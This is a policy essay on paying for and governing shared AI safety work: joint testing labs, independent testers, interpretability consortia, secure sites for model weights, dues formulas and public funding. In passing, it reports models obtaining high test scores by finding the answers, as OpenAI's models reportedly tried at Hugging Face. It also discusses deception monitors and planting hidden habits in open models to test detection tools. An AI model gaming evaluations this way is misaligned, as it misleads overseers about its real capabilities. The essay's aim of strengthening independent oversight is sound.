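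IFP, an American think tank, has estimated that the American centre would need $26 million a year for basic tests and standards, and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. The larger budget includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. It sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million.

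An evaluation budget that is enough now may not be enough for long. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how a model's score depends on how many tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) the tester lets it use. For about 8 percent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, models succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens per task. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI reports that Irregular, a private testing company, also found that models showed more ability with larger token budgets.

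Suppose a laboratory gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and pays $5 per million tokens. If every attempt uses its full token budget, the tests cost $12,500 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $250,000 at 50 million. At a billion tokens, which one recent model used in an attempt to rebuild a piece of software, they cost $5 million, so one set of tests on one model would take up most of IFP's computing budget. The real cost would be lower if attempts succeeded early or tokens became cheaper, and AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Developers could also usefully contribute in kind by supplying the computing for tests of their own models at cost.

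A joint laboratory would save the most on writing tests, because each model would still need its own run. At IFP's prices, five developers that each built a full set of evaluations and standards would spend $123 million in total, while a joint laboratory could build one set for $24.6 million. But the laboratory would have to keep paying for new tests. IFP expects evaluations to last for many years before they need major changes, which looks optimistic for hacking. AISI earlier estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could usually complete was doubling every 4.7 months. With a large token budget, the best models can now usually complete tasks that take a person 14 hours, and at that doubling rate they would reach 20-hour tasks in less than three months.

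### Paying for tests that members cannot read

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers, like developers, have secrets to protect. Test questions are one example, because a score means little if the developer saw them beforehand.

The companies funding a joint laboratory would also have their own models tested there, so they would have to pay for questions they could not read. Members could confidentially nominate dangers to test for, much as drug companies nominate proteins, and the laboratory's staff could then write the questions. To show members and the public what the money had bought, the laboratory could publish its methods and any questions it had replaced, except for some biological questions that would have to stay secret.

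Anyone can use published test questions for free, but a laboratory can charge for running a test. Refusing to test non-members would be a mistake, because the developer that stays out may be the one with the most dangerous model. A per-model fee, like the per-well fee that the Marine Well Containment Company charges, would let a small developer take part without joining. The laboratory could download open-weight models and test them without asking anyone. Members would pay for tests of their rivals' products, but they would also learn about dangers that already affect everyone.

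A mistake in a shared test can also affect every developer that uses it. AISI used to limit its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens per task. If a joint laboratory had set that limit, all its members would have underestimated their models in the same way. A model can also get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure if it finds the answers, as OpenAI's models tried to do at Hugging Face.

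Members should therefore keep running their own evaluations, and the laboratory could pay a second, independent team to check its work. If two tests each miss a danger one time in five, and their weaknesses are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the few testers know one another's methods and their tests will share some weaknesses. It would still justify some duplication, especially for the most serious dangers.

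### When the tested companies pay the tester

Philanthropists and AI developers provide most of the money for testing organisations, according to Brundage and colleagues. A contract can guarantee the tester's fee whatever the result, but the tester may still worry about losing the next contract or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" of company accounts before the 2008 financial crisis.

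In other professions, an auditor's independence is in doubt when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its income. A tester that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 percent, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and suggest that testers could take on other work to depend less on a few large developers.

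In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits. Brundage therefore has an interest in a larger auditing industry. But the warning about who pays is more credible because it concerns one of that industry's main sources of income.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the testers. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would provide roughly $50 million to $250 million, which would fund at least one organisation on the scale of AISI except at the bottom of that range. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and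 testers would have to switch to assessing a different developer after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

Under this plan, a developer could no longer reward a lenient tester with another contract. But all the developers would still benefit if the fund paid for easy tests, so it would have little independence if they controlled both its budget and the appointment of its administrator. Contributions based on capital spending would also be unfair to companies that own their data centres, because a rival that rents its computing spends much less on buildings and chips.

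Other proposals would take the choice of tester away from the industry. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, because developers would typically select and pay the private organisations that certified them. It favours compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would risk losing money if they judged a developer too generously. That is a better incentive, although such insurance would be hard to price. Brundage and colleagues also list regulator-run funds, payments from large customers and an industry levy, but they recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

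For evaluations, a fund with an independent administrator seems a better fit than a laboratory that its members manage. The fund could still pay for a permanent laboratory, which would keep its staff together and maintain the tests. Members would need to pay for several years in advance, so that they could not withdraw funding after one bad result.

### Interpretability tools and private weights

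Developers rarely publish what they spend on interpretability, but most of the cost is probably people. At IFP's rate, a joint team of 40 would cost $14 million a year before computing costs. Companies pay their best researchers far more than the government does, so $30 million might be more realistic. Six developers splitting that equally would each pay $5 million a year.

Developers already release some interpretability tools for free. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying its open Gemma models. In 2025 Anthropic released a library for tracing how an open model arrives at its output. Academics can use both without access to a commercial model's weights. Transluce, a non-profit tester, specialises in evaluations of a model's internal workings. But methods that work on a small open model may fail on a much larger private one, so somebody has to test them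 there before anyone relies on them.

How much developers reveal to rivals by sharing depends on what the joint project produces. A general method, such as a way to find which internal signals become active when a model lies, reveals little about any particular product. But engineers usually have to fit the method to a model's weights before using it, and the fitted version can reveal part of the model's design, including the number and width of its layers. A list of findings can reveal more. For example, it might reveal that a developer has trained its next model heavily for a job it has not announced.

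Members could therefore divide the work as MELLODDY's drug companies did, developing the general method together and each fitting it to their own models in private. Each member would then tell the others how well the method worked, without sharing the details. It might report that a lie detector caught 80 percent of planted lies but also flagged 5 percent of honest answers. Members would have to agree on how to test the method, since a developer could make it look better by planting obvious lies.

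Because interpretability can also improve products, companies might keep their best ideas and give the joint team only what they could spare. Hiring the team directly and letting it choose its own problems would help. The companies could still ask it to start with monitors that detect deception, which probably improve a product less than methods for changing how a model works.

Those who don't pay could still use any published method, but the cost is low enough that members might tolerate this. A grant fund or a small consortium that publishes its results openly would therefore suit interpretability better than a company that has to earn money from its tools.

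Including open-weight developers would give the consortium willing suppliers of the models its researchers could study most freely. For example, the consortium might train a hidden habit into an open model, give the model to several teams and see which tools found the habit. Anyone could repeat the experiment, so a large member could not easily promote its own method over a better one.

### One secure building for several companies

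RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that companies and governments should reach level 5 together before they combine their work on making AI more capable. Otherwise, he warns, reckless groups would probably steal what the joint project developed.

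Before he founded AVERI, Brundage saw a choice between large AI data centres with weak security and secure government ones that were presumably much smaller. He proposed that companies share a site's electricity supply and guards while each kept its own chips. He also wanted regular attempts to break in, perhaps by the National Security Agency (NSA), and limits on how much any employee knew about the whole project. Those limits would reduce the damage from a leak, but he recognised that too many would make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

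Confidential computing could reduce the need for trust between the companies. It processes data in a protected part of a chip that the data centre's owner cannot read, so a developer could run its model on a rival's machines without revealing the weights. Brundage considered this impractical for frontier AI at the time because a full-sized model did not fit in the protected parts. He added that individual companies had little bargaining power with Nvidia and other chipmakers, since everyone wanted more chips. He concluded that governments would have to push for better security.

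Developers could also act together by paying a chipmaker to develop the protection or promising to buy the result. Chipmakers' investment in ASML is a precedent for paying a common supplier. If the protection became good enough, developers could test their models in ordinary data centres and might no longer need a special building. That possibility makes the building a riskier investment, so members could start with a small or rented site and expand it only if better chips failed to arrive.

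Any price for level 5 is largely guesswork, because it depends partly on hardware that chipmakers have yet to perfect. The cost of ordinary chips is easier to estimate. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading AI computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. A testing site would need far fewer chips than a company training frontier models. If it bought the equivalent of 5 percent of the 2026 cluster and replaced the chips after three years, it would spend about $95 million a year on them.

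Storing several companies' models at a joint site could also make theft more likely. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its weights from its own data centre and a 1 percent chance of losing them from the joint site. If it keeps copies in both places, its total risk is about 3 percent. Spies would also try harder to get into the joint site, because a thief who succeeded might take five companies' models at once.

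The joint site could delete each model after testing it. A copy that stayed for two weeks would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the developer's annual risk, assuming the danger was the same every day. An attacker already inside could wait for a valuable model to arrive, so the site would still need strong protection. Separate chips, encryption keys and staff for each company would make it harder to steal everything in one attack, but would also reduce the savings from sharing.

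A jointly owned facility makes sense if several developers will use it regularly, since members can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. But independent testers and small developers should be able to rent time there, so that the owners can't use it to shut out competitors.

### Splitting a bill of $300 million

Suppose five developers build a secure site with its own testing laboratory, at a combined cost of $300 million a year. This figure is invented but plausible. IFP's $84 million for a fully equipped testing centre and $95 million for chips would leave $121 million for the building, electricity, security and a small interpretability team. The five developers have revenues of $60 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. The table gives their annual dues in millions of dollars under three rules, before and after the largest member leaves.

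| Member's revenue | Dues by revenue | By revenue, without the largest | Equal shares | Equal shares, without the largest | Dues capped at 90 | Capped at 90, without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 120 | left | 60 | left | 90 | left |
| $40 billion | 80 | 133 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| $30 billion | 60 | 100 | 60 | 75 | 72 | 90 |
| $15 billion | 30 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 36 | 90 |
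| $5 billion | 10 | 17 | 60 | 75 | 12 | 30 |

Under revenue-based dues, every member pays 0.2 percent of its sales. If the largest company leaves, the others have to pay two-thirds more to keep the site open. The second-largest might decide that membership is not worth $133 million and leave too. The remaining three companies would then owe $180 million, $90 million and $30 million, and the project would probably collapse.

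With equal shares, one departure raises everyone else's dues by only a quarter. But the smallest company pays 1.2 percent of its revenue, 12 times the rate of the largest, and may never join. In the capped version, no member pays more than $90 million, and the others make up the difference in proportion to their revenue. This makes the project less dependent on its largest member at first. If that member leaves, however, the company with $15 billion in revenue pays $90 million instead of $36 million. The members would need to agree beforehand whether to lift the cap in that case or make the site smaller.

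The dues also affect who controls the project. If votes are proportional to revenue-based dues, the largest developer has 40 percent of them. It can form a majority with either the second- or third-largest, while those two also need the fourth to outvote it. With the cap, any two of the three largest have a majority. If every company instead has one vote, the three smallest can outvote the two that pay $200 million of the $300 million. The largest two might not accept that for spending decisions.

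However votes are allocated, a developer that pays 40 percent of a tester's income can influence it by saying it might withdraw. That share is also far above the limit of 10 or 15 percent for a single client. The members could require two years' notice, as SEMATECH did, so that the largest member would owe another $240 million before leaving. They could also build up a reserve in the first few years. Either would give the laboratory time to replace the money if a member withdrew over an unwelcome result.

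An independent board would protect against capture better than a careful voting formula. Members could vote on the total budget and the size of the building, while outside directors chose the tests, appointed the head of the laboratory and decided what to publish. The directors would need fixed terms, and members should not be able to dismiss them over a test result. A large member could still leave, but it would have to do so openly and explain why.

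Public matching funds would make departures less damaging. If a government paid half, revenue-based dues would fall to $60 million, $40 million, $30 million, $15 million and $5 million. If the largest member then left, the second-largest would pay $67 million, still less than its original $80 million. In return, the government could insist on open results and low fees for small developers. The largest member would still supply a fifth of the total budget, so the laboratory would not be fully independent of it.

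The members would also have to define revenue. A company that earns most of its money from advertising will not want its dues based on all of its revenue, whereas a company that sells only AI would owe dues on everything it earns under either definition. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but companies often sell AI as part of a larger product and could shift income from one part to another. An independent accountant could apply a common rule. The companies might prefer three or four revenue bands with fixed dues, because small disputes about revenue would then seldom change what anyone paid.

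### A facility that the government pays for

A government could pay the full $300 million itself. Developers would have no dues to negotiate, no member could threaten to leave, and the tester would not depend on the companies for its income. Rival developers might also trust a public body with their weights more readily than a site they owned together. AISI is the best evidence that this can work, since developers give it access to models before release and it has maintained a large technical staff.

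However, AISI's early access depends largely on close relationships with the companies, so it still has a reason to avoid upsetting them. It would need legal powers to test a model whose developer refused. Taxpayers would also pay for safety work on products that bring their developers billions of dollars, and a developer that expected the government to do the work might spend less on its own tests.

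The American centre's recent history is much less encouraging, and shows how a tester that doesn't depend on developers can still end up depending on politicians. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials, its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry, while others thought the connection might bring the centre more money.

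The centre's funding is also uncertain. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously supported a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Even $100 million would pay for only a third of the hypothetical facility, and Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorised. IFP supports another bill, the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to let companies and philanthropists help fund the centre's work. The foundation could pay for staff exchanges and equipment, but if it paid for evaluations, the developers would again be funding the body that evaluates them.

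Some federal testing is also secret. An executive order from June 2026 directs national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed hacking test could help attackers, but a secret test cannot reassure customers or teach other developers anything.

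The Federation of American Scientists suggests using existing federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These centres do not rely on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Using them could be cheaper and faster than building a new site, though they would need many more chips to test frontier models. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions, so this would improve the quality of the tests more than it would protect them from political pressure.

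Public money may be easiest to use for interpretability, because researchers can develop tools on open models without any developer's permission or a secure facility. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and students access to shared computing and data that they could use for this work. The same House committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent. In Europe, Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing and want middle-sized countries to pool such resources to build their own frontier models. A small part of that capacity could support shared safety research, although American developers might hesitate to send their most valuable model weights abroad.

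A government could also collect the money from developers and give it to an independent tester. A levy of 0.2 percent on the five companies in the example would raise the same $300 million as their voluntary dues, but none could avoid it by leaving the group. The levy could cover foreign developers that sell in the country and exempt small ones. It would require a law, and politicians could still interfere with the tester or spend the money on something else. Congress could reduce these risks by giving the tester a fixed share of the levy for several years and requiring it to publish its results.
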